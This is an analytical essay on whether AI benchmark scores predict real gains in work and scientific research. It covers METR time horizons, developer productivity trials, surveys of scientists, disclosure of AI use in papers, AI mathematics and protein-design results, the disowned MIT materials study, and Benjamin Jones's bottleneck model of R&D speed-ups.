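AI appears to do better on tests of managerial thinking. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) uses 615 questions from 238 business-school cases. One is whether a hospital should promote an excellent doctor who doesn't fit its collaborative culture. An AI grader checked each answer against a list of points from the instructor's solution. Three leading models covered 82 to 88 per cent of the points, but covered every point on only 32 to 50 per cent of the questions. Scores for OpenAI's models rose by about 23 percentage points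 in two years, with gains on both numerical and non-numerical questions.

AI's analysis of management problems improved during the same period as its mathematics, as we would expect if research scores predict performance in other jobs. But a business case includes all the relevant facts, and the student's answer doesn't affect anyone. A real manager would have to find out why the doctor's colleagues were unhappy, and then tell the doctor about the decision.

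### Does longer work mean harder work?

METR's time horizon depends on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. This is true in software, but a large MIT study found it only weakly true of ordinary work.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, took the O*NET tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least a tenth of the time. They wrote realistic examples of these tasks and gave them to more than 40 models. People with experience of the job rated the models' answers from 1 to 9, where 7 meant a manager would find the work just good enough to use without edits. The preliminary results cover over 3,000 tasks and 17,000 ratings.

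When a task took ten times as long, the log-odds of success fell by only 0.31, enough to lower a success rate of 60 per cent to 52 per cent. In METR's software tasks, each doubling of length lowers the log-odds by about 0.6. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so it lowers the log-odds by 2.0, enough to lower a success rate of 60 per cent to 17 per cent.

The weaker relationship changes what a time horizon means. Mertens and colleagues estimate that by the third quarter of 2025 the best models had a 50 per cent chance of success on tasks that take a person a week, but only a 70 per cent chance on one-hour tasks. A week-long horizon here doesn't imply that shorter tasks are nearly solved, though it might in software. METR doesn't consider time horizons meaningful when the relationship between length and difficulty is too weak, and the average slope in the MIT study is well below METR's threshold.

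The Remote Labor Index supports the same conclusion. The Center for AI Safety found that AI was no less likely to succeed on longer projects. AI finished some digital art and coding projects in minutes but still could not do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music.

The ratings may explain part of the flatness in the MIT results. A survey rater checking a week's worth of work could easily miss mistakes that would show up in use, and longer work has more room for them. The slope also varied between job families, and in about three-quarters of them it was indistinguishable from zero. Success rates ranged from 47 per cent in law to 73 per cent in installation, maintenance and repair, but these figures cover only the parts of those jobs that involve text.

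Mertens and colleagues project average success rates of 80 to 95 per cent by 2029 on most of these text-based tasks if progress continues at the recent pace, which they regard as an upper bound. The newest models they tested date from 2025, so the projection leaves out improvements made in 2026. Near-perfect work would take several years longer because the slope is so gentle that reliability improves slowly at every task length.

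### Time horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons for several other kinds of work from published benchmark scores. These estimates are rough because METR often had only a benchmark's overall score, and so assumed that difficulty rose with task length as it does in software.

| Type of work | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
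|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer's visual interface | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla's system) | Not comparable | About 20 months |

Research-type scores thus gave a fair idea of how fast computer use was improving, but greatly overstated how good it was. METR put computer use about two years behind. A fiftyfold gap is 5.6 doublings, which take just under two years at four months each. At the rate of progress in driving, the same gap would take more than nine years to close. A forecaster needs to know the other field's own rate of progress, which can't be inferred from research scores.

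Computer use has since improved much. GPT-5.5 scored 78.7 per cent on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of one of the tests that METR used. People scored about 72 per cent on the original. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent, with partial credit, on the harder OSWorld 2.0 and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Inaccurate clicking was a major cause of failure in 2025. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right place on a screen, the score rose from 76.9 to 92.7 per cent.

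METR's comparison left out most of the skills needed in management and nursing, which METR identified as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

### Which work will AI automate first?

Another objection to the proxy is that AI may automate research late, not first as many people expect. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made this argument in 2025, reasoning that a scientist's job involves much more than reasoning alone. Their Epoch AI article, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, also argues that research contributes less to growth than most people assume.

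They took O*NET's list of 14 tasks for medical scientists and judged whether an AI could do each one by abstract reasoning alone, which includes writing, coding and mathematics. They judged that it could do only six, including writing articles, applying for grants and advising doctors, and only one of the six was among the five most important tasks. The other eight needed laboratory skills, equipment, coordination with people or long projects. They argued that by the time AI can do all of that, it will already be able to do a great many routine jobs.

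Weighting the tasks by O*NET's importance scores gives the six a combined share of 40 per cent, against 43 per cent by simple counting. The conclusion holds either way, but it does depend on how the tasks are labelled and on whether medical science is typical of research.

Critics have several replies, most of which concern AI research more than medicine.

The simplest argument is that if the first AI workers are expensive to run, companies will use them to replace highly paid people, and AI researchers are paid very well. This argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now. In the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, and the projects take a person 25 hours on average. That is about $6 per hour of human work, which is cheap enough to compete with clerks as well as researchers wherever the results are good enough.

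Critics also argue that exceptional ability adds more value in research than in other work. A brilliant mathematician may be worth many competent ones, while a brilliant payroll clerk is worth perhaps two. An AI that reasons extremely well but has other weaknesses could therefore be valuable in research first. Events in 2026 support this for mathematics, since AI proved famous conjectures within months of failing five out of six freelance projects. But proving theorems is only part of a mathematician's job, and Erdil and Barnett were writing about automating whole jobs.

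Researchers can also fail many times before they succeed. A mathematician can throw away 99 bad proofs and publish the hundredth, but a surgeon can't discard failed operations. The argument is strongest where a bad attempt takes little time or money and is easy to recognise, as with proofs and small programming experiments. It applies rather badly to a drug study that takes two years.

Light regulation makes AI research easier to automate than nursing or law, where rules may require a human to do certain things, but it gives no advantage over data entry, which is also lightly regulated. AI companies also know their own research better than they know other jobs. They have years of internal records to train on and can tell at once whether the result is useful. This familiarity may be the strongest of the replies, but it applies to one small field, and success there would be weak evidence of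 progress in jobs that the developers don't understand.

### A medical scientist's tasks in 2026

Erdil and Barnett's labels depend on a narrow question, whether reasoning alone is enough. Now that AI can operate software fairly well, a better question is how much of each task an AI could do with a computer but no hands. Their eight failed tasks then look like this:

| Task (O*NET importance) | What an AI with a computer might do | What remains |
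|---|---|---|
| Follow safety procedures with toxic materials (92) | Very little | Nearly all of it |
| Evaluate effects of drugs, parasites and so on (91) | Analyse results | Run the experiments |
| Plan and direct studies (87) | Plan, schedule, monitor data | Lead the staff |
| Prepare and analyse tissue and cell samples (87) | Analyse images | Prepare the samples |
| Develop methods and instruments (78) | Design, analyse, present | Build and try them |
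| Study health and physiological processes (77) | Work with existing data | Collect new data |
| Investigate causes and spread of disease (73) | Search records, model the spread | Take samples |
| Use laboratory equipment (70) | Run the control software | Load and maintain it |

These are judgements, and a working scientist might dispute several. Some of the original passages also look generous, because setting standard drug doses depends on trials and teaching laboratory procedures usually means demonstrating them.

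Even so, seven of the eight failures become mixed tasks. If an AI could do the computer half of each mixed task and all of the six tasks that passed in 2025, it could do about 66 per cent of the job, weighted by importance, instead of 40. This would take the sort of ability OpenAI describes in GPT-6 Astra, which works directly in specialised scientific software. But the model's scores on LifeSciBench and GeneBench Pro suggest that AI can't yet do the computer half reliably.

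On balance, the change supports Erdil and Barnett's argument about the order in which jobs become automatable. The computer skills that would let an AI do half of a mixed laboratory task would also let it update customer records or process invoices, which involve no sample preparation. A payroll clerk's job could therefore become almost fully automatable while a third of the medical scientist's still required a person in the laboratory. In mathematics, which needs no laboratory, the order could easily be the reverse. Forecasters would get earlier warning about office jobs by tracking how well AI uses scientific software than by tracking when it can replace a scientist.

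## Comparing scores with what happens in real research

Forecasters who expect faster research to raise growth need to know whether scientists who use AI get more research done, not whether AI could replace a medical scientist. High benchmark scores don't guarantee an increase in research, because a benchmark supplies a clear question and a way to mark the answer. A working scientist has to come up with both, as well as do all the work that the AI can't.

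The evidence comes mainly from randomised trials, surveys, acknowledgements in papers and counts of results, and each kind has its own bias:

| Evidence | What it measures | Usual bias |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | Time or output with and without AI | Too low, if people who depend on AI won't take part |
| Surveys of time saved | What users believe | Too high, because enthusiasts answer and people misjudge their own speed |
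| Acknowledgements in papers | Use that authors admit | Too low, because many authors keep quiet |
| Counts of results | Papers, proofs or code | Too high, if quality falls or developers announce only their successes |

Randomized trials deserve the most trust. Researchers choose at random who may use AI, or for which tasks, so the most eager and capable people don't all end up on one side of the comparison. But trials take so long that the models in them are often obsolete before the results appear.

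### Trials with software developers

Much of the trial evidence is about programming. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2024), Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined experiments on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. The companies chose developers at random to receive an AI assistant that suggests code as they type. Those who used it completed about 26 per cent more tasks, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 46 per cent. Less experienced developers gained more.

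METR (2026) found the opposite with the tools of early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on open-source projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

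The two results may not conflict. An assistant is probably less useful to someone who already knows the code thoroughly, and Cui and colleagues counted finished pieces of code while METR measured time. Both results are also out of date, because neither group of developers had anything like the agents of late 2026.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

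| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals include zero, so the trial could not establish that AI saved any time. The blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated an average speed-up of 6 per cent. The developer who seemed to gain the most was only an estimated 25 per cent faster.

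These figures are probably too low, as METR itself argues. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, between 30 and 50 per cent held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but only two with it.

Holding back even a few tasks like that can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine ordinary tasks of four hours each, on which AI saves 5 per cent of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. If the developer submits only the nine, the measured saving will be 5 per cent. Across all ten tasks, AI cuts the work from 56 hours to about 36, a saving of 35 per cent.

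In November METR tried a design that avoids this problem. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone did the same task and nobody had to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 users took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

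That is a big improvement from one model to a later one, and it fits the rise in benchmark scores much better than the earlier trials do. But it comes from a single task, which resembles a benchmark more than most research does because a computer can measure how fast a script runs. The design also can't show how much either model saves compared with no AI.

Faster coding may not lead to more finished software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and compared those that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them late or not at all. This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because it assumes that the firms would otherwise have developed in similar ways, but it covers everything from the first line of code to the finished product.

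After firms adopted coding agents, their developers wrote 30 per cent more lines of code and submitted 23 per cent more pieces of work for review. The number of completed jobs did not rise significantly, and Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase of more than 12 per cent. They found no evidence that the jobs had become bigger, which could have explained why developers wrote more code without completing more jobs. Reviewers took longer, left more comments and sent more of the code back. Counts of submitted code, which Cui and colleagues relied on, may therefore overstate what a firm gains.

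### What scientists report

The best recent survey of AI use across science as a whole is in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The survey covered 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they reported saving almost seven hours a week.

A scientist who saves seven hours in a 40-hour week does 40 hours' work in 33, and so could do 21 per cent more in the full week. For the 50-hour week that many academics work, the gain is 16 per cent. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* treated a productivity gain of 10 to 20 per cent as a minimum. If the scientists' answers are accurate, research reached that minimum about four years early.

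But the answers may well overstate the time saved. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have brought in too many frequent AI users. Codreanu told Hall that 46 per cent of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking what the AI produced. If a typical scientist spends a quarter of the seven hours on checking and hadn't already subtracted that from their answer, the net saving is 5.25 hours. The gain in output then falls to between 12 and 15 per cent, which is still within Epoch AI's range.

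METR's first trial gives a stronger reason to doubt the scientists' estimates. Developers in the trial believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had made them 19 per cent slower. An error that large would wipe out the seven hours that scientists estimate they save. AI has improved a great deal since then, so scientists are unlikely to be wrong by as much, but nobody has checked their estimates against measured times.

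Surveys of technical workers give much larger numbers. METR surveyed 349 workers in early 2026, and the median answer was that AI had made them three times as fast. They put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR (2026) has some doubts about even the lower figures, partly because its own staff, who may have remembered how wrong the developers had been, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

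How much AI speeds up a task can differ from how much value it adds, because people also use AI for things they would not otherwise have done. A biologist who uses AI to build an interactive chart in ten minutes instead of a day has worked dozens of times faster. But if the biologist would never have spent a day on the chart, AI has saved no time, and the benefit is the value of the chart itself.

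Estimates of time saved can also fall while the models improve. In surveys by Atlassian, which sells software to development teams, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68 to 26 per cent in a year (InfoQ, *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell*, 2026). AI may have started to cause more work elsewhere, since only 28 per cent reported noticeably less friction than before AI. Or developers may have forgotten how long tasks used to take. A forecaster who took both surveys at face value would conclude that AI became much less useful that year, even though the models improved rapidly.

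Codreanu and colleagues report that scientists put most of the time they save back into research. But 41 per cent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection.

A backlog can grow even while science speeds up. If a laboratory used to have ten ideas a year and test eight, and now has 20 and tests nine, its backlog grows by 11 a year instead of two. It may also be testing better ideas, if the scientists can tell which of the 20 are good. The survey can't show whether they can, though it did find a tilt toward safer questions.

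### Which tasks scientists give to AI

If benchmark scores reflect usefulness, scientists should use AI most for the tasks it does best. *How scientists use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) supports this. Anthropic sorted about 207,000 research sessions by task and compared them with the time researchers spend on each task. For the 20% of tasks on which AI should be most capable, the share of Claude use was two to four times the share of research time. The bottom 20%, which includes most physical work, had hardly any use.

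The comparison is not fully independent, because a language model supplied the ratings of what AI can do. It also provides little evidence about importance. Scientists use Claude mostly for data analysis and writing, but they rated generating ideas and collecting data as the most important tasks. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) summarizes the study as showing that scientists don't use AI most on the problems they say are hardest.

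ChatGPT's users look similar. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages about science. After about a third of requests, the scientists asked the AI to clarify, check or revise its work. In the accompanying survey, 98 per cent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, though people who sign up for such a plan are unlikely to be neutral about AI.

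Forecasters mostly follow benchmarks that test calculation, proof or programming. An AI that gets better at FrontierMath may be no better at summarising 40 papers on soil bacteria, which is closer to what a typical scientist asks it to do. Scores on research mathematics could therefore rise for a year without most scientists noticing much difference, or stay flat while most scientists notice a clear improvement.

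### Acknowledgements in papers

Papers can be used to measure AI use without relying on volunteers. Many authors now state whether they used AI, and Epoch AI has counted these acknowledgements in preprints (papers posted online before peer review).

Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4 per cent in April to 25 per cent in August 2026. About a quarter of these, or 6 per cent of all the preprints, credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that 17 per cent of biology preprints acknowledged language models, almost as many as acknowledged specialised tools such as AlphaFold.

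Acknowledgements depend on what a field considers worth mentioning, so we can't conclude from them that mathematicians use AI 50% more than biologists do. A biologist has to name AlphaFold because other laboratories need to know how the predictions were made, but may see no reason to mention a chatbot that edited the English. A mathematician who got a key step from AI has a stronger duty to say so, because the argument is the paper's whole contribution.

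Physics World's *Scientists are failing to disclose their use of AI despite journal mandates* (2026) reports that researchers at Peking University analysed more than 5.2 million papers in 5,000 journals and found that far more authors use AI than disclose it. In a sample of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023, only 76 disclosed an AI writing tool. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) puts this at about one in 40 of the papers in which the researchers suspected AI use.

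The Scientist notes that their detection method also can't easily distinguish text that AI wrote from text that AI polished. Multiplying Epoch AI's counts by 40 wouldn't correct them, because 17 per cent would become 680 per cent. Researchers who posted recent preprints must be a good deal more open about using AI than those in the Peking University sample.

Surveys also suggest that acknowledgements miss a lot of AI use. Aiken and colleagues (2026) cite a worldwide survey in which 58 per cent of researchers used AI tools in 2025, up from 37 per cent a year earlier. Liang and colleagues (2025) searched over a million papers for words that language models favour, and estimated that by September 2024 AI had modified up to 22 per cent of the content in computer science and up to 9 per cent in mathematics. The share of mathematics papers acknowledging AI use reached 4 per cent only a year and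 a half later.

The sixfold rise from April to August probably reflects a greater willingness to acknowledge AI as well as greater use of it. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) recounts that an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points can be the same distance apart in May, and that OpenAI announced results on ten more problems on 1 August. After that, mathematicians had better reasons to try AI and less reason to be embarrassed about using it. Acknowledgements are therefore a decent indication of whether AI use in a field is rising, but a poor measure of how quickly.

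### Counts of papers

Counting papers seems more objective, since the count doesn't depend on authors admitting that they used AI. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million preprints and found that scientists who started drafting with language models then produced 23.7 to 89.3 per cent more papers, depending on their field and background.

Even the low end of that range is above the gain implied by the seven hours. Scientists may have adopted AI just as they were about to write more anyway, for example because a project was ending. AI also makes it easier to split one study into two papers. The extra papers may also be worse. Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex writing used to go with better papers but now tends to go with weaker ones when authors use language models. The number of papers could therefore double without any increase in what scientists find out.

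### Mathematics and protein design

Individual discoveries are harder to dismiss than counts of papers, and in mathematics they came soon after the high scores. GPT-6 Astra nearly saturated the hardest part of FrontierMath in September 2026. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture. The conjecture dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus, and it implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. OpenAI reports that it had the proof on 18 October and a computer-checkable version in Lean the next day.

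On 26 October, OpenAI also released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This settles half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but said it did not properly credit the human work it rests on, as Douglas, Gross and colleagues explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers, was made with AI and followed in November.

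So a forecaster who took the FrontierMath scores as a sign that AI would soon do important mathematics was right. The results on FrontierMath Erdős would have badly misled the same forecaster, because GPT-6 Astra solved only 3 per cent of its unsolved problems, even though that benchmark's task is much closer to proving an open conjecture. The most likely reason for the mismatch is that a company can spend vastly more than the benchmark's $300 per problem. It can also try many conjectures and announce only its successes.

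These theorems don't show how much faster ordinary mathematics has become, because most mathematicians work on questions that no AI company will spend heavily on. A better guide to their work is the share of preprints that credit AI with a substantial contribution, which is 6 per cent, though that figure is from August and is probably out of date.

In biology, by contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reported in November that general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. The proteins were meant to bind to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets. About 11 per cent of the designs bound, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

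That is impressive for a general-purpose model, but less remarkable by the standards of the field. *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (Watson et al., 2023) had already reported a 19 per cent success rate for a specialised system. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the targets and tests were different.

At a success rate of 11 per cent, a laboratory has to make and test about nine designs, on average, for each one that binds. To be 95 per cent sure of getting at least one, it needs to test 26, because the chance that all 26 fail is 0.89 to the power of 26, or just under 5 per cent. This assumes that the designs succeed or fail independently. If one target is much harder than the others, the laboratory could test far more than 26 designs for it and still get nothing. A protein that binds may still be toxic, unstable or useless as a drug, and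 finding out takes further experiments.

An 11 per cent success rate would be more than enough in mathematics, because a computer could reject the wrong proofs, whereas somebody has to make and test every protein. The same score can therefore mean that AI has transformed one field but is only helpful in another.

Robots could narrow the difference, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can still automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that anything involving animals is much harder. In an interview in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu likewise said that discovery still depends on kinds of work that AI may not be very good at yet.

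### The materials study that MIT disowned

For a few months, economists thought they had strong evidence that AI speeds up laboratory research from start to finish. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. The paper described a large American company that had given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing materials, randomly choosing which teams got it first. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed 39 per cent more patents, and new product prototypes rose by 17 per cent.

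Unlike any other study, this one appeared to combine the rigour of a randomised trial with real scientists in a real laboratory and results that ran from idea to product. Newspapers covered it, other researchers cited it widely, and the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised it publicly.

In January 2025 a computer scientist who knew the materials field asked Acemoglu and Autor how the tool worked and why nobody had heard of such gains. They couldn't resolve the doubts and took them to MIT, which carried out a confidential review. In May, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It gave no details, citing student privacy law.

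The materials study was risky to rely on because no second source gave evidence of gains that large in a laboratory. The paper also had not been peer reviewed when it became famous, and outsiders could not check the data because the company was anonymous, but plenty of honest studies have the same weaknesses. For example, Chen and Stratton's data are proprietary, and only Anthropic and OpenAI can see their own users' conversations.

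MIT's decision removes one estimate of how much AI helps materials scientists, but it isn't evidence that AI doesn't help them. Forecasters can test how much they relied on that estimate by recalculating without it. A forecaster who averaged the 44 per cent with two other estimates of 5 and 11 per cent would have expected a gain of 20 per cent, compared with 8 per cent without the disowned study.

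## Converting faster tasks into faster research

There is no reliable study of how much AI speeds up laboratory research from start to finish, so forecasters have to estimate it from the gains on separate tasks. Averaging those gains can greatly overstate the overall speedup. If a biologist spends half the year analysing data and half on experiments, and AI makes only the analysis a hundred times as fast, the average gain is about fifty times, but the biologist will make discoveries at most twice as fast because the experiments take as long as before.

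In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones models how gains on particular tasks combine, and explains why enormous gains on some of them may add up to a modest gain overall.

### Research as a set of tasks

In the model, a research project consists of tasks such as choosing a question, collecting data and writing up the results. People can do any of the tasks, and machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI, can do some of them. A laboratory uses a machine for a task only if the machine gets at least as much done per dollar as a person would. The laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible.

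The effect of AI then depends on the share of tasks that machines do, on how good they are at those tasks, and on how far good work on one task can make up for poor work on another. A parameter called θ (theta) represents the last of these, the strength of the bottlenecks. The rate of progress is proportional to

(average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

where r is the output of each task. The value of θ determines what kind of average this is. If θ is 1, it is the ordinary average. If θ is −1, it is the harmonic mean: divide 1 by each output, average the results, and divide 1 by that average. As θ falls, the weakest tasks count for more, and at minus infinity only the weakest one counts. Jones assumes that θ is below zero.

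The choice of average matters a lot when some tasks improve far more than others. The ordinary average of 1 and 100 is 50.5, but their harmonic mean is 1.98.

The harmonic mean describes how long a job takes when its parts follow one another. If half of a job becomes instant and the other half takes as long as before, the whole job takes half as long, and no further improvement to the first half will help. Jones (2026), in the lecture *AI in Research & Development*, sums up the point as "Bottlenecks kill infinities" and gives cancer research as an example.

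### What better machines are worth

Suppose machines get better at the tasks they already do, while people go on doing the rest. The rate of progress rises by this multiple:

speed-up = (1 − s(1 − λ^(−b)))^(−1/b)

- s is the share of research spending that goes on machines before the improvement.
- λ (lambda) is how many times better the machines become.
- b is θ / (θ − 1), which is just a convenient way to rewrite the bottleneck parameter.

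In the harmonic case θ is −1, so b is 1/2 and the formula becomes 1 / (1 − s(1 − 1/√λ))².

Jones sets s at one third, because wages make up about two-thirds of R&D spending in American and OECD figures. If machines become ten times better, λ is 10 and 1/√λ is 0.32. A third of the remaining 0.68 is 0.23, and subtracting that from 1 leaves 0.77. Progress is then 1/0.77², or about 1.7 times what it was. If machines become infinitely good, 1/√λ falls to zero and progress is 1/(2/3)², or 2.25 times what it was.

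The 2.25-fold speedup combines two speedups of 1.5 times each. Suppose a project takes 12 months, and machine tasks take up four of those months and a third of the budget. If those tasks become instant and free, the project takes eight months, which is 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can also spend the saved money on the remaining tasks, increasing their funding by 50%. If that makes them 1.5 times as fast, the project takes five and a third months, which is 2.25 times as fast as before.

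The second part disappears if money can't speed up the remaining work. A biologist waiting for mice to age, for example, can't shorten the wait by hiring more people, so the speed-up would stop at 1.5.

 Hiring more people does nothing for a biologist who is waiting for mice to age, and the speed-up would then stop at 1.5.

AI is also only one kind of research machine. Much of the third of research spending that doesn't go to wages pays for buildings, materials and instruments, which a better language model doesn't improve. If AI covered half of the machine tasks and became infinitely good at them, progress would be only 1.44 times as fast.

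These ceilings depend moderately on θ. If machines account for a third of spending and are infinitely good, the speed-up is 3.4 when θ is −0.5 and 1.8 when θ is −2.

### Why breadth counts for more than brilliance

The ceilings are low because people still do all the tasks they did before. The picture changes if AI takes over some of those tasks as well. The formula then becomes

speed-up = (λ^(−b) × s × (1 − ρ(1 − γ))/γ + ρ(1 − s))^(−1/b)

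where γ (gamma) is the share of all tasks that machines do at the start, and ρ (rho) is the fraction of the human tasks that people keep. Jones assumes that machines start with half of all tasks. With θ still at −1 and machines still at a third of spending, the formula gives these speed-ups:

| Human tasks that AI takes over | Machines no better than now | Ten times better | Infinitely good |
|---|---|---|---|
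| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 225 |

If a laboratory's machines are already ten times better, making them perfect raises its speed-up only from 1.7 to 2.25. Using the same imperfect machines for half of the remaining human tasks would raise it to 4.1. Once AI does a task well, the time and money go on the tasks it can't do, so reducing the number of those tasks matters more than further improving AI at the tasks it already does.

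Automating more tasks is not enough by itself, however. If AI took over 90 per cent of human tasks but the machines were no better than now, progress would only double. Once AI does nearly everything, quality matters a great deal again, as the difference between 14 and 225 shows.

Jones uses the model to test whether millions of brilliant AI researchers, which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", would make progress ten times as fast. With θ at −1, they would have to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks to do so, however brilliant they were. If they took over 60 per cent of the tasks, they would need to become about a hundred times better, and at 80 per cent about ten times better.

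Enthusiasts are most likely to quote the figure of 225, but it is very sensitive to its assumptions. It requires every research machine, including telescopes and centrifuges, to become infinitely good. If half of the machine tasks stay as they are, the speed-up falls to 18. It also depends heavily on θ: with everything else unchanged, it would be about 58 if θ were −2 and about 3,400 if θ were −0.5. The exact strength of bottlenecks matters much more when predicting a dramatic acceleration than a modest one.

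All these multiples are for the initial jump in the growth rate. If each discovery makes the next one harder to find, as Jones thinks likely for economic growth and for computer chips, the growth rate will later fall back towards its old level.

### Estimating the quantities from benchmarks

Jones wants researchers to design benchmarks that supply the numbers for this model. The researchers would start with a research outcome, such as a working drug, list the tasks that lead to it, and measure people and AI on each task.

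For a single task, the relevant ratio is the AI's output per dollar divided by a person's. On the physics calculations in TheoPhysEval, for example, the ratio was about 275 before anyone checked the answers. The share of tasks on which AI is reliable and the ratio is at least 1 gives an estimate of γ.

The ratios then have to be combined in a way that reflects the bottlenecks. Suppose AI is 100 times as cost-effective as people on half of its tasks and equally cost-effective on the other half. The ordinary average is 50.5, but with θ at −1 the model's average is 3.3. The ordinary average would therefore be too high by a factor of about 15, even if every task had been measured correctly.

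Jones's example is PaperBench, which tests how well AI can replicate machine-learning papers. Since the best system scored 21 per cent, Jones suggests that AI could take over about 21 per cent of replication tasks. The benchmark also recorded how long people and AI took, which helps with the cost comparison.

That reading of the score is a bit generous. The 21 per cent is a weighted average of grades, so it isn't quite a share of tasks, and a system that passes a part once may not pass it reliably. The result is also from 2025, so it is more useful as an example of the method than as a measure of current AI.

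Estimating the bottleneck parameter requires an experiment. Researchers could give some teams much more help with one task, such as coding, and measure how much faster they finish the whole project. The help would have to be very large for the results to be informative. If a project has two equally important tasks and one improves by 30 per cent, the ordinary average rises by 15 per cent and the harmonic mean by 13 per cent, a difference that almost no experiment could detect. If the task improves tenfold, the ordinary average rises to 5.5 times its original level and the harmonic mean to 1.8 times.

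When θ is below zero, a laboratory spends a smaller share of its budget on machines as they improve, because it needs less money to get enough out of them. It spends a larger share as machines take over more tasks. So if laboratories spend a growing share of their budgets on AI while it gets better and cheaper, AI is probably spreading to new tasks, or the bottlenecks are weaker than Jones thinks.

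### Why an average score can mislead

A student who gets 98 per cent of the answers right in an exam has done very well, because the marks add up, but Jones points out that a rocket with 98 per cent of its parts working will probably not fly.

The same is true of a long calculation. If it has 50 steps, each with a 98 per cent chance of being right, and one error ruins the result, the result will be right only 36 per cent of the time. A system that was right 96 per cent of the time on each step would score almost as well on a benchmark, but would complete the calculation correctly only 13 per cent of the time.

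Researchers can improve those odds by giving the riskiest steps to people and checking the others. If checking catches nine out of ten errors, the chance of success in the 98 per cent case rises from 36 to 90 per cent. Jones therefore expects that AI's ability to check its own work may determine how many tasks people can safely hand over. Until AI can do that well, people have to do the checking, which may itself be a bottleneck.

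### The evidence for strong bottlenecks

The main estimate of θ comes from earlier work by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones on teams of scientists and inventors. They gave each person a citation-based index and examined how a team's success depended on its members' indices. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Watch out for the weakies!* (2019), the less-cited members predicted a team's impact better, and that impact was typically close to the harmonic mean. If one author's papers usually get 100 citations and another's get 10, their joint paper can expect about 18, rather than the arithmetic mean of 55.

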